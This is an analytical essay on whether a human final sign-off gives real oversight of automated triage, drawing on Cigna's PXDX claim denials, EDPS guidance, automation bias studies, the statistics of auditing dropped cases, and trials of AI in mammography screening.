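# Does a human final sign-off give real oversight of automated triage pipelines?

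## Sign-off, triage and what oversight requires

In a triage pipeline, software sorts cases first and a person decides afterwards. Hospitals, insurers, courts, employers and social media companies run such pipelines, usually because they have more cases than qualified people to judge them. Programmers now do something similar when they approve the work of AI agents. The software is the filter, the person is the reviewer, and the sign-off is the reviewer's final approval or rejection of what the filter presents. Many laws and company policies rely on the sign-off as the safeguard against the filter's mistakes.

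One insurance claim shows how automated triage and human sign-off can fit together. In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay and told him in a letter with a company doctor's signature that the test was not "medically necessary". In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna doctors come to sign such letters. Cigna keeps a list called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and software compares each claim with the list. If the codes match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors for denial. Former employees told the reporters that the directors signed these denials in batches, without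 opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

According to the company's internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of physicians' time in total. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his medical records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test is how a deficiency is detected. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

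Cigna disputes much of this. The company told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) puts the last brief on class certification in March 2027, so the court has not yet decided how the doctors reviewed claims.

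A physician formally decided every one of those claims, but the physician's approval may not have been a real check on the filter. The same doubt arises wherever a person signs off on what software has sorted.

### What the filter leaves for the reviewer to do

Filters do four different things, and each leaves the reviewer with a different job.

| What the filter does | What reaches the reviewer | The reviewer's job |
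|---|---|---|
| Removes cases | Only the cases that the filter passes | Judge the passed cases, with no view of the dropped ones |
| Labels cases | Each case with a tag, such as "high risk" | Judge the case and decide how much the tag should count |
| Ranks cases | All the cases, in order of urgency or promise | Decide how far down the list to read |
| Recommends a decision | Each case with a proposed outcome | Agree, or override the proposal |

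Most real filters combine several of these. Cigna says PXDX paid some claims automatically, without a doctor seeing them, and the former employees say it sent the others to doctors with a denial attached. A doctor would therefore never see a mistaken payment, and would see a mistaken denial with the decision already filled in.

The categories also overlap in practice. A ranked list of 400 applicants works as a removal filter once the recruiter stops reading at number 30, and a label works as a recommendation once staff know what usually happens to cases with that label. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending.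 Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS concludes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on such advice should presume the decision is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

These differences limit how far evidence from one field applies to another. A radiologist who looks at every scan, with the software's marks on it, can in principle find a tumour the software missed, but a recruiter who receives only a shortlist cannot find a good applicant the software left out, however carefully they read it.

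### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who sees the right cases may accept the filter's output too readily and give too little weight to evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor signs a mistaken denial although the patient's record contradicts it. It also leads to omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour in a part of the image that the software left unmarked.

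The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down despite contrary cockpit indicators, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Linda Skitka, Mosier and a colleague argued in 2000 that the main cause was people's habit of saving mental effort, more than any belief in the computer's superior authority.

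Other researchers emphasize excessive trust, which may call for a different sign-off design. Making evidence easier to consult should help reviewers who skip it to save effort, but those who trust the system too much may look at contrary evidence and defer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these patterns weak and strong automation bias, and both probably occur. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) surveys 35 experimental studies and, drawing on an earlier review, identifies mental overload and trust as the most important factors. People are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. They also check less when a system has a good record, so as a triage filter improves, its remaining errors may become more likely to get past the reviewer.

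Automation bias doesn't explain every bad sign-off, though. Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach, and they exclude mistakes that stem from an unreasonable workload. If the former employees' description of PXDX is accurate, many of its denials don't meet that definition. A doctor with 1.2 seconds and no open file cannot realistically weigh the evidence, and training on cognitive bias would not change that.

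People also sometimes trust algorithms too little. Experiments on "algorithm aversion" have found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may reject its advice even when it outperforms them. So a reviewer who often overrides the filter is not necessarily a good check on it, because some of those overrides will be mistakes.

### The five conditions

A human sign-off provides oversight only if the reviewer will notice and correct the filter's mistakes. The usual argument, that a person oversees the process because a person signs off, leaves out this step, which depends on five conditions.

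1. Coverage: the reviewer sees the cases where the errors lie. A recruiter with a shortlist cannot rescue a good applicant whom the filter has dropped.
2. Independent evidence: the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the filter. A doctor who sees only the codes that the software has already compared can do little more than repeat the comparison.
3. Ability to tell right from wrong. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country, the EDPS reports, often lacked the training to interpret a tool's scores for the risk of severe partner violence.
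4. Power to act: the reviewer has the time and the authority to disagree. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, says that her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.
5. Correction of the filter: the reviewer's disagreement changes how the filter treats later cases. The outside doctor's finding got van Terheyden's bill paid, but the next patient with the same codes benefits only if somebody also changes the list.

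Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases...* that Day was finding wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in the files she reviewed. In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She says her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes and put her on a performance improvement plan. This is one employee's account, and nurses prepared the files, so it isn't evidence about automated filters. It does show how an employer can penalize a capable reviewer for reviewing carefully.

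Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose that 40% of a filter's errors are in the cases it passes to a reviewer, and that she stops half of the errors she sees. The sign-off then stops 20% of the filter's errors. Even if better evidence, more training and more time let her stop every error she sees, 60% of the filter's errors would still get through, because they are in cases she never sees.

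The need to correct the filter is the condition most open to reasonable dispute. In a single case, a reviewer who stops a wrongful denial seems to give that patient a real check, even if the software never changes. This is less convincing over thousands of cases, because the same fault keeps coming back and the reviewer has to catch it each time. For errors in cases the filter drops, correcting the filter is the only remedy, because the reviewer has no chance to stop them one by one.

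### How the EDPS draws the list

The EDPS report addresses many of the same issues. It discusses twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that automation leaves human judgment unaffected and that no automated decision takes place if a person supervises the system. It calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the system gives the operator a means to intervene, and the operator has the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions".

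Power to act here means having both the means to intervene and the agency to override. The EDPS rightly separates the two, because an organisation can supply one and withhold the other. Advisers in Poland's employment service had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

Requiring access to relevant information is looser than requiring independent evidence, since the information could be the filter's own explanation of its output. The EDPS itself cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, in which wrong treatment recommendations with simple, easily readable explanations led to significantly worse choices of antidepressant. An explanation helps a reviewer who can compare it with something else, but otherwise it may just make the recommendation more persuasive.

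The EDPS does not list coverage or correction among the four conditions, but it discusses both elsewhere. It warns that when staff review only a sample of decisions, errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, and it recommends feeding audit findings back into the system. It also recommends expertise and training, again outside the four conditions. The difference arises partly because the EDPS focuses on an operator who watches a system in real time, whereas oversight of a triage pipeline depends heavily on which cases the operator sees.

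The five conditions omit one item on the EDPS list, fitting intentions, and this is a gap. Part of it belongs under power to act. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review while their managers set targets for volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, but one could equally say that the staff had no time to do the job properly. The results of a field experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals are harder to fit under the five conditions. Participants in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who has the evidence, skill and authority to stop an error can still see no reason to do so.

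### Someone to blame, and something to trust

A sign-off can be useful to an organisation without providing oversight, because it supplies somebody to hold responsible. When patients sued Cigna, the company argued that its doctors' role satisfied the health plans' promise of a decision by a medical director. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Responsibility may support oversight by encouraging a reviewer to look harder, but it can also fall on a person who had little control over the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The EDPS advises organisations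 to respond to a failure by examining alert thresholds, procedures and workload before asking why the operator didn't stop it.

A sign-off can also make a decision easier for the public to accept. The EDPS warns that both the organisations that run these systems and the people affected by them may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch any error. It is hard to tell from the Cigna case how much a signature adds to acceptance. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, but former employees attributed this to the hassle of appealing over a few hundred dollars. Van Terheyden, who is a doctor, was suspicious of the letter from the start.

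Misplaced confidence does more damage inside the organisation. Managers who expect a reviewer to catch the filter's mistakes have less reason to test the filter thoroughly before deploying it, and the EDPS warns that some will put off testing for this reason. A nominal sign-off can then leave a pipeline with more errors than it would have had with no reviewer.

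## Errors in cases the reviewer never sees

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can only judge the cases that arrive. When a filter removes cases, the share of true targets that the whole pipeline finds, its sensitivity, is the product of two other shares:

pipeline sensitivity = filter sensitivity × reviewer sensitivity

Suppose 100,000 cases contain 1,000 targets, such as cancers, fraudulent claims or suitable applicants. The filter passes 10,000 cases to the reviewer, including 950 of the targets, and the reviewer finds 90% of those 950.

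| | Cases | Targets | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the reviewer | 10,000 | 950 | 855 |
| Dropped by the filter | 90,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 855 |

The filter passes 95% of targets and the reviewer catches 90% of those, so the pipeline's sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Of the 145 targets missed in every 1,000, the filter drops 50 and the reviewer overlooks 95. Even a perfect reviewer could recover only the 95, so the pipeline can never find more than 95% of the targets.

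The reviewer finds 90% of the targets among the passed cases, but might do better or worse if they had to read everything. The filter has raised the prevalence of targets from 1% to 9.5% and given the reviewer ten times as long for each case, which may well help. It may also have dropped mainly faint targets that the reviewer would have overlooked. Filtering therefore doesn't necessarily make a pipeline worse. With the filter, the pipeline finds 855 targets, which is 55 more than if the reviewer would have found 800 among all 100,000 cases, but 45 fewer than if they would have found 900.

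### Auditing the dropped cases

An organisation can look for the filter's misses by having someone check a random sample of the dropped cases. This is a good idea, but it takes a larger sample than most people would guess. In the example, only one dropped case in 1,800 is a target, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none is (1 − 1/1,800)^1,000, or about 57%. In that event, the audit would find no misses even though the filter had dropped 5% of the targets.

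If an audit of n randomly sampled dropped cases finds no targets, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate of targets among dropped cases is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a fraction p of the dropped cases are targets, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975.

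A clean audit of 1,000 cases thus puts the rate of missed targets below 3 in 1,000, which still allows for 270 among the 90,000 dropped cases. With that many misses, the filter's sensitivity would be 78%. To show that the filter missed no more than 50, the auditor needs about 5,400 clean cases, because 3/5,400 equals 50/90,000. That is more than half the number of cases the reviewer already reads.

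All 5,400 cases also have to be free of targets. If the filter had dropped 50 targets, that would happen only about one time in twenty, and even if it had dropped just ten, it would happen only 54% of the time. Each target the auditor finds loosens the bound, and the auditor then has to check more cases to restore it. The calculation also assumes that the auditor never overlooks a target. An auditor who overlooks 10% of them would need to check 6,000 cases.

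The rule also applies to subgroups, so an audit gives a looser limit on the error rate for small ones. If only 100 of the 5,400 audited applicants were over 60, finding no errors among them would show only that the filter was wrong about fewer than roughly 3% of the applicants over 60 that it removed.

How many cancers a mammography filter misses can depend heavily on its cut-off. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* tested software that scores each exam from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer, using 9,581 Swedish exams that included 68 cancers. Radiologists could have skipped the 1,829 exams with scores of 1 or 2 without missing any cancers. By the rule of three, the true rate among such exams could still have been as high as 1.6 per 1,000, compared with about 7 per 1,000 in the whole set. Skipping every exam with a score of 5 or less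 would have removed about half the reading but missed seven cancers. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible, so a human reader would probably have caught most of them.

Organisations can spread an audit over many months only if the filter and the cases stay much the same, which they may not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography software at 12 British screening sites needed a new threshold because the incoming data had shifted. Audits from before such a shift are weak evidence of how the filter performs after it.

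Auditors can find more misses per hour by concentrating on cases that scored just below the cut-off, provided most of the filter's misses are there. Part of the sample should still be random, because this approach would overlook targets that scored far below the cut-off. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the cases a reviewer sees, measure the reviewer's catch rate but not how many targets the filter dropped.

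### Selective labels

Without an audit, many of the filter's misses are never detected, because a dropped case often has no recorded outcome. A recruiter eventually learns how the people they hired perform, but not how the people the software rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision being evaluated also determines which cases get a label, such as "good hire" or "cancer".

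In the worked example, the organisation's records would contain 855 confirmed targets, all of which the filter passed. The filter's sensitivity calculated from those records would be 100% instead of the true 95%. Retraining the filter on the same records wouldn't help much, since they include no confirmed examples of the targets it drops. The fifth condition, correction of the filter, depends partly on the first because reviewers can send back corrections only for the cases they see.

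The same problem can affect published research. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven retrospective studies of software that reads mammograms. Two counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Most of the others also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. In one Spanish study, the software gave low-risk scores to 13 of 113 cancers, a sensitivity of 88%, and all 13 were interval cancers. If the researchers had counted only the 98 cancers found at screening, they would have reported a badly misleading sensitivity of 100%. The 88% figure may be slightly low, since some of the 13 may not have been visible on the original images.

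Breast screening programmes can count interval cancers, because a tumour that everyone missed will often cause symptoms within a few years and then be recorded in a cancer registry. Social media companies can find some of their missed cases through user reports and appeals, which can bring a case back to a human moderator. Other pipelines have almost no way to find theirs. For example, if Cigna's software pays a claim by mistake, neither the patient nor the doctor has much reason to complain. Mammography is therefore close to a best case for learning what a filter misses, and results from it may not carry over to fields where missed cases go unrecorded.

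### Mammography with less human reading

Two radiologists usually read each mammogram in European screening programmes, and around 97% of exams are normal. Three large studies have tried different ways to reduce human effort on exams that software rates as low risk.

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, software sent breast-screening exams with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist instead of the usual two. High-risk exams still went to two, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the total reading workload fell by 44%. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading and followed them for two years, so the researchers could count the interval cancers in each group.

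Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a substantial reduction or a modest increase. The result still met the trial's standard for noninferiority, an increase of no more than 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

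The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit. Ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the group screened with the software, compared with 262 in the control group. Despite these 76 extra detections, that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years (82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later, and some might never have caused trouble. The trial also can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks on the images. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the control group's exams to see how it changes radiologists' performance on low-risk and high-risk images (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

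In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every exam. The same was true in PRAIM, a German study that kept both readers and used software to tag exams as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist who used the software. Bunk co-founded Vara, the Berlin company that makes it. The software tagged 57% of exams as normal, and the radiologists using it spent 43% less time on those, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the rest. The researchers could not time exams that radiologists read without the software, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the tag and how much from normal-looking images being quicker to read anyway.

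Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. These cancers, which the filter missed and a human reader caught, made up 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. Among the women whose exams were read with the software, radiologists recalled 1,905 for further tests despite a normal tag. Of these, 20 had cancer and the rest were false alarms. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the study as a whole.

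The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. Those using the software found 13 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged exams, while those working without it found 23. But the software users also recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged exams, which inattention alone would not explain, and the counts are small. Experiments that deliberately give radiologists wrong advice are a better test.

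Eisemann and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Radiologists using the software had found 17.6% more cancers than the control group, and this advantage fell only slightly in the simulation, to 16.7%. Recalls went from 2.5% below the control group to 15% below.

The advantage remained because the software also alerted radiologists when they passed an exam it rated highly suspicious. These alerts prompted them to look again and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, whereas leaving the exams tagged as normal unread would have missed 20 cancers. Removing cases from review cannot increase the number of targets found unless something also improves the review of the remaining cases. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams exactly as they did in the study, which they may not. PRAIM was also not randomised. Radiologists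 chose for each exam whether to use the software, often after seeing its tag, and the comparison relies on a statistical correction for that choice.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this arrangement prospectively in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They put the exams of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel. One was ordinary double reading without software. In the other, software automatically reported 19,917 low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with the software's help. Because every woman still had a standard human reading, the researchers could see what the partly automated procedure would have missed.

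OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two procedures together found 252 cancers. The filter dropped 11 of these (a sensitivity of 95.6%), and the radiologists found 228 of the 241 it passed (94.6%), so the partly automated procedure had an overall sensitivity of 90.5%. Two radiologists who read everything without software found 198 (78.6%). The filter dropped one cancer per 1,811 dropped exams, almost the same rate as in the worked example.

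Cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. Recalls went from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, exceeding the trial's limit of a 5% relative increase. The partly automated procedure recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, roughly the same yield per recall as ordinary reading. The software was also less reliable on tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. These made up less than half of all exams but included nine of the 11 dropped cancers.

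The 95.6% figure is probably too high because of selective labels. A cancer in the dropped pile counts only if the two radiologists in the ordinary procedure found it, so any cancer that both procedures missed is absent from the 252. The trial also could not use interval cancers to compare the procedures, because every woman went through both.

### Good results without oversight

In Córdoba, the partly automated procedure left almost two thirds of exams without any human check and still found more cancers than full human reading. Missing oversight therefore doesn't always lead to bad outcomes. A pipeline lacks oversight of its dropped cases if nobody would notice the filter's mistakes there, even if the filter is excellent. A pipeline with full human coverage can also do poorly, as when the ordinary readers missed 54 cancers that the partly automated procedure found.

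The evidence for better outcomes is incomplete. Much of the gain in detection is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and that in some women would never become dangerous. It accounts for more than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM, and in Córdoba in-situ cancers rose by 35% while invasive cancers rose by 10%. Of the three studies, only MASAI has reported interval cancers for each group, and it kept a human reader for every exam. It seems likely that leaving low-risk exams unread can work about as well as double reading, but none of these studies has followed women under that arrangement long enough to show it.

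A hospital that adopts the Córdoba procedure could reasonably justify it by the software's measured sensitivity, but not by radiologist sign-off, because radiologists would sign off on only a third of the results. The hospital would also find it harder to repeat the measurement. The researchers knew about the 11 dropped cancers because radiologists were reading every exam in parallel, and a hospital that adopted the procedure would no longer have those readings.

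In September 2026, Vara announced a European certification that allows its software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main study behind the product, instead tested AI-supported double reading. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate, recall rate and other signals, and returns the site to full human reading if they leave set limits. The safeguards listed in Vara's announcement do not include random human reading of exams the software has cleared.

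Monitoring of this kind should catch a serious breakdown, but a small decline would be hard to detect. At PRAIM's overall rate, a site that screens 10,000 women a year finds about 62 cancers, and chance alone moves that number by about eight in either direction. If the software started missing three more cancers a year, the detection rate would barely change.

A random audit at a single site would not do much better. A site would need about 8,700 readings that find no cancer to show that its cleared exams contain cancer at no more than twice the rate in PRAIM's tagged pile, but it would have only about 5,700 cleared exams in a year. Pooling the sites makes the audit manageable. Vara says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If all of them used the new mode, 8,700 readings would be about 6% of one month's cleared exams. The auditors would probably find a cancer or two and have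 to extend the sample, and they could still miss a fault confined to one site's equipment.

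## Radiologists and wrong advice

A radiologist who reads every scan with software's help is better placed than most reviewers to catch the software's errors. The image is evidence independent of the software, and the radiologist has years of training in reading it and is formally free to disagree. If radiologists often miss the errors anyway, reviewers with weaker evidence and less training will probably do worse.

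### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for grading breast images. Next to each image the radiologists saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

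| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist thus gave the right category to two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, and a very experienced one to five or six. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. That group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

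The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the radiologists saw advice with every image. Good advice may have raised some scores while bad advice lowered others, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated the 12 images unaided. The AI system was also simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the test images. Radiologists who noticed so many errors should have grown suspicious, so the experiment would understate how much a more reliable tool's wrong advice misleads them. On the other hand, nobody's health depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have tried less hard than they would at work. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

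A smaller experiment in Milan used subtler errors. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists review 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists who saw the advice first followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time, and those who saw it after their own reading changed a correct answer to match it 33.9% of the time. Both rates fell by about half when the software also highlighted the parts of the image behind its recommendation.

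That result seems to conflict with the antidepressant experiment, in which simple explanations made wrong advice more harmful. The results may differ because a radiologist can compare a highlighted area with the image. But Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that highlighting indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

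### False alarms and missed findings

Wrong advice can be a mark on healthy tissue or a missing mark on diseased tissue. Experience seems to protect radiologists much better against false marks than against missing ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how false marks from a commercial detection tool affected radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans twice, once with the tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

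Without the tool, the three inexperienced readers rated these harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. Moderately experienced readers' "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The three very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both with and without the tool.

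The tool also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few readings the drop was not statistically significant. Some doctors would accept that trade-off because a missed aneurysm can be fatal.

Even readers who recognise a false alarm may not act on their judgment. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the tool's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. Under the five conditions, these readers could tell correct findings from wrong ones but lacked some of the power to act.

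An AI tool's missed findings misled much more experienced readers in Britain. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The mammograms included genuine errors by the tool, which had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 exams without cancer.

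For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. The readers had therefore been able to see many of these cancers, and the evidence was still on the screen when they missed some of them the second time.

On the wrongly marked exams, by contrast, the readers improved, correctly clearing 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. This may show healthy scepticism about false alarms, or the tool's low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers, in which case they were relying on the software here too. The tool scores each mark out of 100 and displays any that score 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal exam with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged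 that exam unaided, but only two did so with the tool.

All ten readers used the tool in the second round, so if they were generally more reluctant to recall women that time, this could also have contributed to both changes. The test set also contained far more tool errors than ordinary screening would. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes and suggest that the readers searched less thoroughly when the tool flagged nothing. But the rate of fixations on the missed cancers fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. I would be surprised if such a small change explained the whole fall in sensitivity.

 

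A mark on an image shows the radiologist where to look and what to check, but when a mark is missing, the radiologist has nothing to disagree with. A French experiment fits this explanation. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists a first reader's annotations and let them accept, dismiss or add to them. The odds that the second radiologist would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from software as when it came from a colleague. Most of this difference came from dismissing the software's false alarms. But the extra scrutiny didn't make up for the software's lower specificity, and final decisions were correct less often when software read first (80.8% against 85.0%). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

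### Changing how common cancer is

Software can also influence radiologists without advising them, by changing how common cancer is among the exams they read. Readers miss more targets when targets are rarer, according to Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

Some adjustment to prevalence is rational. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In a list where half the women have cancer, the odds of cancer start at 1 to 1 and the shadow raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one woman in 200 has cancer, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 10 to 199, or about 5%. The same shadow is therefore a much stronger reason to recall a woman on the first list. But readers adjust by feel, and may adjust too far or keep old habits after the prevalence changes.

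Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied an extreme case by having three radiologists read 758 exams from ordinary Swedish screening as a single list. Half of the exams were from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years, but the radiologists did not know the proportion. They read the list first without software and then, six weeks later, with it.

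| Who read the exams | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half the list cancer, no software | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, same list, with software | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

On the enriched list, the radiologists found many more cancers and raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their threshold. That is plausible, but prevalence wasn't the only difference. The study radiologists were different people, they had no earlier images or patient histories to consult, and their false alarms had no consequences for anyone.

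The software's threshold had been set to match radiologists in ordinary screening, and using it moved the readers back towards that standard. With its help they found 16 cancers that they had missed before, but missed 39 that they had previously found. They were most likely to drop a finding when the signs were subtle. A programme that both enriches the list and shows the software's result would therefore influence its radiologists in opposite directions, so the net effect is hard to predict.

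Real filters raise prevalence much less than this. Wolfe points out that removing half the exams from a screening population would raise prevalence only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. In Córdoba, where the filter removed almost two thirds, prevalence rose from 0.8% to 2.1%.

The effect on low-risk exams may matter more. In PRAIM, about one in 5,800 of the exams tagged as normal contained a cancer, so a radiologist who read 10,000 of them in a year would expect to see fewer than two. Keeping a human reader for low-risk exams adds coverage, but that person has to stay alert for cancers that almost never appear, on exams the software has already tagged as normal.

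### Radiologists who neglect good advice

Other research has found the opposite problem. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's probability estimate for each disease. The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of almost two thirds of the radiologists, so most participants would have improved by copying them.

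On average, the AI's estimates didn't make the radiologists more accurate, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test, but their results held up when they defined the right answer in other ways.

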